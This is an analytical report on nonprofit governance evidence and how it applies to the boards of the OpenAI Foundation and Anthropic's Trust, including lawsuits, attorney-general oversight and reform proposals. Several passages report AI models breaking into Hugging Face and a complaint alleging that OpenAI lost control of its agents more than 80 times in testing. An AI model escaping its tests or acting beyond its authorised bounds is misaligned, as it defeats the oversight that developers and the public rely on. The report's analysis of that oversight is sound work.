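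The survey shows that directors sometimes abuse charities, but not how often. It found 152 incidents over eight years, a tiny number compared with the number of American charities. A follow-up paper, *Pillaging of Charitable Assets* (Fremont-Smith, 2004), explains that prosecutors keep much information private and that charities often deal with wrongdoing internally. Newspapers are also more likely to report a theft than a board that slowly neglects its purpose. Two-thirds of the incidents in the first survey involved alleged crimes, but that share may reflect what becomes news more than how boards usually fail.

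The follow-up covered crimes by employees in 2003 and found 32 cases, with about $7.1 million allegedly stolen. The largest theft was $1.9 million, by the finance chief of a United Way charity in Michigan. Almost all the cases ended in guilty pleas or convictions, which Fremont-Smith took as a sign that prosecutors bring only cases they expect to win. A later collection of press reports, *Fraud and Corruption in U.S. Nonprofit Entities* (2015), describes 115 frauds. It is also selective, since it includes only frauds that someone detected and a newspaper covered.

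### How often charities do business with their directors

Lawful deals between charities and their directors rarely make the news, so researchers have to ask charities about them. *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Ostrower, 2007) reports the first nationally representative survey of American charities' boards. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, sent questionnaires to charities' chief executives in 2005 and received 5,115 replies, a response rate of 41%.

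Overall, 21% of the charities had bought or rented something from a director or a director's company in the previous two years. Of the charities that did so, 74% had paid the market price in at least one deal, 51% had paid less in at least one, and under 2% had paid more. Large charities differed sharply from small ones:

| | Spending under $100,000 a year | Spending over $40 million a year |
|---|---|---|
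| Did business with a director | 15% | 45% |
| *Of the charities that did:* | | |
| Got something below the market price | 58% | 24% |
| Had a written conflict of interest policy | 30% | 97% |
| Required directors to disclose financial interests | 18% | 96% |
| Had other directors review the deals beforehand | 90% | 66% |

These deals are sometimes a form of donation, as when a director who owns a building rents a room to a small charity cheaply. Charities' representatives made this argument in 2004, when Senate Finance Committee staff proposed restricting such deals. The survey somewhat supports this argument, though only 17% of the charities involved said a ban would be very difficult for them. The argument is much weaker for large charities, because three-quarters of them got no discount.

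The answers came from chief executives, who may have negotiated the deals themselves and would be reluctant to admit overpaying. They may also have been unaware of some deals, since three-quarters of the charities that reported none did not require directors to disclose their interests in the charity's suppliers.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to OpenAI. Nearly all the large charities had a conflict of interest policy, but at a third of those that did business with their directors, other directors had not reviewed the deals beforehand. An organization can have a policy without applying it to a particular purchase, so OpenAI's statement that it has a strong policy is little evidence of who examined the Cerebras contract.

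Nonprofit finance expert Dan Prives objected that nearly 85% of the charities in the survey spent less than $2 million a year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Board Study Slanted Too Much Toward Smaller Charities* (2007). Most American charities are small, so a representative survey will consist mostly of small ones. This does make the overall averages a weaker guide to large organisations, but Ostrower included enough large charities to report on them separately.

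### Which practices go with fewer losses

Since 2008, charities have had to tell the Internal Revenue Service about any significant "diversion" of assets, meaning theft or unauthorised use. A diversion is significant if it exceeds $250,000, or 5% of the charity's assets or yearly receipts. These reports are less selective than news stories because a charity must file them even if no journalist is interested.

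Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, used 764 such reports from 2008 to 2012. They matched each reporting charity with one of similar size, in the same field and year, that had reported no diversion. They compared eleven features of the charities' governance and funding, adjusting for factors such as growth and the number of income sources.

| Feature | Charities with a diversion | Matched charities | Linked to fewer diversions when all eleven are compared together |
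|---|---|---|---|
| Board receives the tax return before filing | 73% | 80% | Yes |
| Outside audit | 52% | 67% | Yes |
| Audit committee | 51% | 64% | No |
| Conflict of interest policy | 66% | 76% | Yes |
| Independent directors (average share of board) | 81% | 84% | No |
| No family or business ties among leaders | 77% | 81% | No |
| Whistleblower policy | 45% | 53% | No |
| Own staff manage the charity | 86% | 92% | Yes |
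| Debt to municipal bondholders | 6% | 10% | Yes |
| Government grants | 46% | 33% | Yes |
| Gifts restricted to a stated use | 40% | 51% | Yes |

Government grants were more common among charities that had lost money to a diversion, but those charities also had more sources of income, which made them harder to control. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that government grants and municipal bonds were each associated with a 38% lower likelihood of a diversion, and an outside audit with one about 35% lower.

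Surprisingly, a higher share of independent directors made no clear difference. But the study used the tax return's loose definition of independence, which every director met at more than half the charities in each group. Because nearly all directors met it, the study can show little about whether independence works. A stricter definition, such as the Danish test, might give a different result.

The absence of family and business ties was also not significant in the main comparison, but it was significant when only each charity's first diversion was counted. This is the study's closest measure of the relationships behind related-party transactions, and it provides only weak evidence that such ties lead to theft.

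The researchers stress that they found associations, not causes. A careful chief executive might both hire an auditor and prevent theft in other ways. Some charities may also ignore their own policies. But well-run charities are probably better at discovering and reporting thefts, which would make good governance look less useful than it is.

The finding on audits is compatible with an older survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that seems to contradict it. Fremont-Smith summarises the survey's 2004 edition, which covered 508 frauds at organisations of all kinds. Organisations with outside audits had lost more than those without, while anonymous reporting systems were associated with the largest reduction in losses. But the survey covered only organisations that had suffered a fraud, so its data exclude frauds that audits prevented, and organisations that pay for audits may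 be larger and have more to steal. Similarly, a hotline may help a charity catch a thief sooner even if having a whistleblower policy does not reduce the number of thefts.

All of this evidence comes from organisations very unlike the OpenAI Foundation. Half the charities with diversions spent less than about $950,000 a year. The study measured stolen or misused assets, but a charity can neglect its mission without anyone stealing from it. For example, if the OpenAI Foundation's directors approved an unsafe model to help the company's sales, they would have no diversion to report.

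### How boards lose control

Charity boards usually choose their own new members, as the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees do. Ostrower found that boards were less active in every part of their work except fundraising if they valued friendship with current directors when recruiting. Boards were more active in several areas, including financial oversight and setting policy, if the organisation's members elected at least one director. These findings support the idea that self-selection weakens boards. However, the activity ratings came from chief executives, and inactive boards may find it harder to recruit strangers. In the same survey, 70% of charities said it was difficult to find directors.

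The survey suggests that letting someone outside the board choose a few of its members would be a simple remedy. Outsiders choose the Carlsberg Foundation's whole board, but they choose no one on the board of OpenAI's charity or on Anthropic's Trust.

Boards also depend on managers to tell them what is happening. In Ostrower's survey, only 21% of charities with a paid chief executive gave that person a vote on the board. Boards that did so were less active in financial oversight and in setting policy, and their charities were less likely to have an outside audit or a conflict of interest policy. Altman has a vote at the OpenAI Foundation because he is a director. The finding is a reason to ask what the Foundation gains from his vote that it could not get by inviting him to meetings. It does not prove that his vote weakens the board, since passive boards may be more willing to give their chief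 executive a seat.

Harris and colleagues also found fewer diversions at charities whose directors received the tax return before it was filed, and at charities with an outside auditor. Both practices let directors compare what managers tell them with another source. Having an audit committee made no clear difference after the researchers controlled for the audit itself. Charities that had one usually had the other, so the data cannot fully separate their effects, but the result is consistent with the case for giving OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee its own engineers or outside testers.

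Business experience alone does not solve the problem. In Ostrower's survey, charities with corporate directors on their boards were more likely to have most of the formal policies that reformers recommend, but those boards were no more active than others except in financial oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filled many of their board seats with chief executives. These directors know how a company should document a conflict, but they may have little time to investigate one.

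Outside enforcement is weak, so boards have little to fear from it. Fremont-Smith's follow-up survey offers limited evidence of this. State attorneys general, who oversee charities, prosecuted only two of the 32 employee cases, while local district attorneys handled more than two-thirds. District attorneys prosecute theft but do not normally examine whether a board is serving its mission. In Harris and colleagues' study, the largest reductions in diversions were associated with bondholders and government grants, which often come with legal rights to inspect a charity's accounts. Outside oversight therefore seems to help when the overseer has both a reason and a right to examine the charity.

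The parallel with AI companies is only partial. Investors and suppliers watch OpenAI and Anthropic closely, but they want to protect their money. A bondholder who prevents theft from a charity also helps its mission, because the charity needs its assets, but an investor who prevents a costly delay at an AI company may harm the company's mission.

Deference to founders has the least statistical support. Harris and colleagues suggest that a founder with too much control could bypass good policies, but they did not measure founders' influence. Ostrower's finding on voting chief executives covers hired managers as well as founders. Leslie's account of groupthink explains how directors might come to trust a founder too much. OpenAI's history is consistent with that account, but one case cannot show how common the problem is.

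### What legal scholars conclude about OpenAI and Anthropic

Aprill and colleagues, writing weeks after Altman's dismissal in 2023, thought OpenAI's original structure was carefully built. They compared it with a tax ruling on a joint venture between a university and a company that made training videos for teachers. Each side owned half the venture and chose half its board, but only the university could approve the curriculum and instructors. The IRS accepted that the venture served the university's educational purpose.

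OpenAI's charity kept far more control than that university did. OpenAI also told investors in one of its companies that "it would be wise" to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". The structure still failed to protect the mission, which suggests that legal drafting alone is not enough.

Aprill and colleagues write that Altman seemed to have gained so much influence in the company and in Silicon Valley that he, rather than the board, was in charge. They add that the employees' protest might have been more persuasive if the employees had not stood to profit from OpenAI's valuation.

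They also identify a difficulty that ordinary charities with subsidiaries don't have. If a museum owns a shop to raise money, the museum's directors can check whether the shop's profits arrive. OpenAI's directors had to judge whether the company was developing AI for humanity's benefit, which they could not determine from the accounts. This is the problem Hansmann described, except that the buyer who cannot judge quality is the charity's own board.

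The article relied on early press reports, some of which suggested that the directors wanted more caution about safety. Toner had already denied that they wanted to slow OpenAI's work, and later testimony focused on Altman's honesty with the board. The article's point about supervision has therefore held up better than its suggestion that the dispute was about speed.

Fan and Nguyen are more critical of the structures themselves. They call the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI "conflict-laden" and ask whether companies that build a public purpose into their governance risk neglecting the ordinary parts of governance. They want lawmakers to amend corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board safety committee. A legal duty would stop a company from abolishing an inconvenient committee. But OpenAI already had a safety committee when its models broke into Hugging Face, so a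 law would also need to specify who may sit on the committee and what information and staff it gets.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, is even more sceptical. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), an essay on OpenAI and Anthropic, he doubts that companies can restrain the profit motive by redesigning their own governance. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter on "superstakeholders" and Lévesque's comparison of three AI companies support similar doubts. If they are right, better rules on recusal and independence would improve individual decisions but not change the companies' direction.

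The experts and former employees who signed *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general, nevertheless thought the charity's control of OpenAI was worth defending. They argued that building advanced AI is not in itself OpenAI's mission. If they are right, the charity's board can decide that the mission requires the company to build less, or more slowly.

Both sides could be right, because they are considering different situations. Tallarita's doubts apply most strongly to daily decisions, when the company always needs money and directors rarely have a clear reason to resist that pressure. Legal control matters more in a rare crisis, when directors have strong evidence of danger and need authority to act. It also gives public officials a legal duty they can enforce if the directors do nothing. Aprill and colleagues were not confident that officials would do so, because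 depleted budgets make it hard for state and federal regulators to intervene effectively.

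## Who can enforce the separation

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face incident. His office supervises charities, but he sued under laws that apply to any business, so he may win without a court deciding whether the Foundation's directors did their job.

### What attorneys general can do under charity law

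State attorneys general are responsible for acting on the public's behalf when a charity's directors fail in their duties. Kathy Jennings of Delaware has authority over the Foundation because it is incorporated there, and Bonta has authority because it operates in California. Either can demand records and go to court to recover misspent money, block a transfer of charitable assets or remove directors.

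Charity law applies to OpenAI Group mainly through the Foundation. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation's directors kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Under OpenAI's abandoned 2024 plan, only shareholders could have acted.

Such a case would be hard to win. Courts usually defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith, and a director could argue that releasing a model would pay for safer ones later. The overlap between the boards might help the state, because judges defer less to directors who also owe a duty to the other organization.

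The attorneys general's conditions make some cases easier, since a missing annual report is simpler to prove than a bad motive. They also require senior executives of OpenAI Group to be available to meet the two offices at least quarterly, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee to be available twice a year. When OpenAI gives its 21 days' notice of a transaction that narrows the Foundation's rights, it must also pay for experts to help the states evaluate it, but this requirement doesn't cover an ordinary contract with a director's supplier.

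Attorneys general also have interests of their own. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California alongside the protection of charitable assets and safety. Keeping a large employer helps the state, but it is not obviously part of a mission to benefit all of humanity. Similarly, in 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general put jobs in the town of Hershey ahead of the school's investments.

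In May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the Foundation's assets and to check whether the Foundation's governance protects against conflicts, according to the Economic Security Project. The coalition has also asked him to investigate the Cerebras contract. He does not appear to have announced either inquiry. An attorney general can decline such requests, and members of the public generally cannot sue in his place.

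### California's suit over the Hugging Face incident

Other states acted before California. Fifteen demanded answers from OpenAI on August 3 (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

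Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants civil penalties and court orders to end the danger. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

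California's suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. A nuisance claim concerns danger to the public, so the state does not have to prove that any director was disloyal. That probably makes the case easier to win, but winning might not change either board. The complaint refers to the Foundation and OpenAI Group together as "OpenAI", although the Foundation is supposed to oversee the Group.

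The case could still produce evidence about that oversight. OpenAI may have to hand over records showing when the Safety and Security Committee learned that models were escaping their tests. If the records suggested that members had knowingly put a release date first, Bonta would have grounds for a separate claim under charity law.

Getting those records may take a while. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. If Bonta is right, he still lacked a full account four months after the incident, despite his subpoenas and OpenAI's promise of quarterly meetings.

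California's AI safety law, SB 53, also lets the state penalize OpenAI if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, a set of rules the company published in May 2026. But OpenAI wrote those rules, and Not For Private Gain found them weaker than the company's Preparedness Framework and largely limited to models in use outside the company. They may not cover the research prototype that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

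Officials with no authority over the Foundation have also used general business law. In a suit filed in June, the Florida Attorney General's Office seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm from ChatGPT. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Bonta is looking "very closely" at both companies (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). Anthropic is not a charity, so any case against it would probably have to rest on general business law.

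### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). At the 2026 trial, he accused Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of aiding the breach. He sought damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

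A donor who makes an ordinary gift usually cannot sue over how the charity uses it. Musk argued that he gave OpenAI money on the condition that it be used for a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public. Money given on such terms can create a charitable trust, and modern trust law often lets the trust's creator enforce it, as well as the attorney general. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations came with no conditions, The Decoder (2026) reports. If that is correct, the donations did not create a trust that he could enforce.

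Musk's case depended on whether he had sued in time. He first sued in state court in February 2024, then dropped that case and filed in federal court in August. He had three years to sue over a breach of trust. OpenAI argued that he was too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case early because the sides disagreed about the facts, according to the Daily Journal.

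On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had waited too long to sue, Michigan Public (2026) reports. The cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to devtake. The jury was advisory, so the judge had the final decision. She agreed and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. His appeal is difficult because higher courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported this one.

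The jury was asked only about timing, so the court did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Altman's investments in its business partners were improper. The trial still revealed more about conflicts of interest at OpenAI than any regulator has, because Musk's lawyers could demand documents and question directors under oath. The list of Altman's holdings and most of what is known about the safety committee's work came out this way.

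Private suits are still an unreliable way to protect a charity. Musk runs a competitor that would have gained from weakening OpenAI, and few other donors could afford such a case. When a charity drifts from its purpose in small steps, a donor who waits until the change is obvious may miss the deadline to sue. California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so Musk's delay does not bar Bonta. But Bonta agreed not to oppose the 2025 restructuring, and would have trouble challenging it now unless OpenAI had misled him or broken its commitments.

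### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Delaware lets only stockholders sue PBC directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares under section 367 of the state's corporation law. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

OpenAI Group is not listed yet, so the 2% rule applies. At its March 2026 valuation, 2% was worth about $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft own far more than that, and Brockman's stake of about 3.5% would qualify him to sue alone. But the nine directors who sit on both boards are a majority of the Foundation's board, so the Foundation could sue only if some of them voted to sue themselves. Microsoft and Brockman have little financial reason to demand more caution.

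Anthropic's listing made it much easier to sue its directors. At the offer price of $83, an investor or group of investors with a total of about 24,100 shares could sue. The Trust does not appear to qualify, because its single share has no market price.

Even a stockholder who qualifies to sue would have to overcome section 365(b), which protects informed and disinterested balancing decisions. No stockholder appears to have won a Delaware ruling that PBC directors gave the public benefit too little weight. In the MPower case, the stockholders wanted a higher price for their shares, and they lost. Investors who own enough stock to sue usually care more about their returns than about the public benefit.

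A stockholder could also argue that a director who weighed profits in a safety decision violated OpenAI Group's charter, which requires directors to consider only the mission in those decisions. No court has decided whether the 2% threshold would apply to that claim.

Stockholders can also sue on a company's behalf when its directors fail to supervise a central risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety procedures, so a stockholder would probably need evidence that directors had ignored clear warnings in bad faith.

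### Who can enforce Anthropic's Trust

If Anthropic refused to seat a director the Trust had elected, the trustees could go to court. Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law lets any stockholder ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds a board seat, and the court handles such cases quickly. The Trust's share pays no dividends, so the trustees would need Anthropic or someone else to pay their lawyers.

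The Trust is harder to enforce against trustees who neglect their own duty. The Trust's lawyers wrote in 2023 that its agreement let the company do this, along with groups of stockholders who had held enough of the company's equity for long enough. The public was not included. A trustee can normally also ask a court to stop a breach by the other trustees.

The company and its large stockholders have little incentive to act against trustees who are too lenient. The Trust is supposed to check the company, and large stockholders are more likely to complain that the trustees are costing them money. If non-voting shares count towards the required holding, Amazon and Google could be among the stockholders able to sue.

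Attorneys general can enforce charitable trusts, but Anthropic's Trust is probably not one, because its purpose includes weighing stockholders' financial interests. Nobody therefore has a clear right to sue on behalf of the people it is meant to protect. If the trustees left a board seat empty for another year, outsiders could criticise them but probably could not make them fill it.

### Securities, stock exchange and tax rules

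Investors can sue if a prospectus misleads them about something important, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can also act. This lets them enforce accurate disclosure, but not loyalty to a mission. Anthropic told investors about the founders' control and its conflicts of interest with cloud companies, so anyone who bought its shares would struggle to claim they were deceived about either.

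Nasdaq requires a listed company's audit committee, or another group of independent directors, to review related-party transactions. Anthropic must comply even though it is exempt from the requirement that a majority of directors be independent. OpenAI Group could probably claim the same exemption if it listed there, since the Foundation appoints its whole board, but the attorneys general's conditions would still require an independent majority. Nasdaq's harshest penalty is delisting, which would hurt the company's shareholders more than it would hurt a director with a conflict.

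The Internal Revenue Service can apply the tax on excess benefits to payments from a company the charity controls. A business counts as an insider if other insiders together hold more than 35% of its votes. Altman's stake in Helion appears to be just below that level, but Brockman has also invested in Helion. Whether Helion counts as an insider could therefore depend on the size of Brockman's holding and on whether he is an insider of the Foundation. The IRS keeps its examinations confidential, so the public may never learn whether it has conducted one.

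### The AI Now comparison of three companies

If enforcement is this weak, a company's legal form may have little effect on its behaviour. Lévesque tested this in a study for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published on November 19, 2026. She compared Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic. She could also compare OpenAI over time, because it has changed its legal form.

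She found that all three put money first, and she attributes this to the cost of building AI. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 despite $33.2 billion in revenue. A company that must keep raising money cannot ignore what investors want, whatever its charter requires.

The comparison cannot fully separate the effects of structure from those of circumstances. OpenAI loosened its structure as its need for money grew, so the same pressure may explain both its new form and its conduct. All three companies also compete for the same customers and researchers, and there is no similar developer free of that competition to compare them with. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* treated Altman's reinstatement as a sign that OpenAI had drifted from its mission, but left open whether Anthropic would keep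 to its own.

The two formal delays by OpenAI's safety committee seem to count against Lévesque's conclusion, but they may have cost the company little. A decision that lost a company a large share of its revenue or a funding round would be a better test, and none of the three companies is known to have made such a decision because its structure required it. The last part of Lévesque's study covers ways to enforce a company's mission, which makes sense if structure alone changes so little.

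### Proposals for stronger separation

If lawmakers adopted the mandatory board safety committees that Fan and Nguyen propose, stockholders could sue a company that had none without first persuading a judge that AI safety was a central risk. But if only Delaware required the committees, companies could incorporate in another state. Among Musk's companies, xAI incorporated in Nevada, and Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas. A federal law, or a state law that applied wherever a company did business, would be harder to avoid.

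A requirement for every startup would also burden companies too small to pose much danger. Lawmakers could limit it to developers of the most capable models.

An easier reform would be for the Foundation to hire its own lawyers, if it does not already have them. A lawyer who advises both the Foundation and OpenAI Group cannot press either one to make demands of the other. A lawyer who works only for the Foundation could tell its directors, in writing, when a deal favours the company.

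A board dominated by dual directors would hire and instruct the lawyers. This problem would mostly be solved if Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano chose the lawyers for any matter on which the two organisations' interests differ. The lawyers would cost very little compared with the Foundation's assets, and would not slow down decisions both organisations agreed on.

A majority of Foundation-only directors would go further, because it could vote to sue OpenAI Group's directors or replace them. OpenAI's argument about fragmented governance is weaker here, because the Foundation could still keep several dual directors. The more serious objection is that the board would still choose its own members, so it could fill the new seats with friends of the company's executives. They wouldn't sit on OpenAI Group's board, but they would be no more willing to challenge those executives. Letting an outside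 body appoint some directors would reduce that risk.

The attorneys general are best placed to demand these changes at OpenAI, but they have less leverage than they had in 2025, when the company wanted their agreement to restructure. They may regain some before OpenAI's planned stock market listing. Investors will want to know that the states do not intend to challenge the Foundation's arrangements, and OpenAI might accept new conditions in return for that assurance. After the listing, any change that lowered the share price would also hurt pension funds and small investors, making it harder for an elected official to insist on one.
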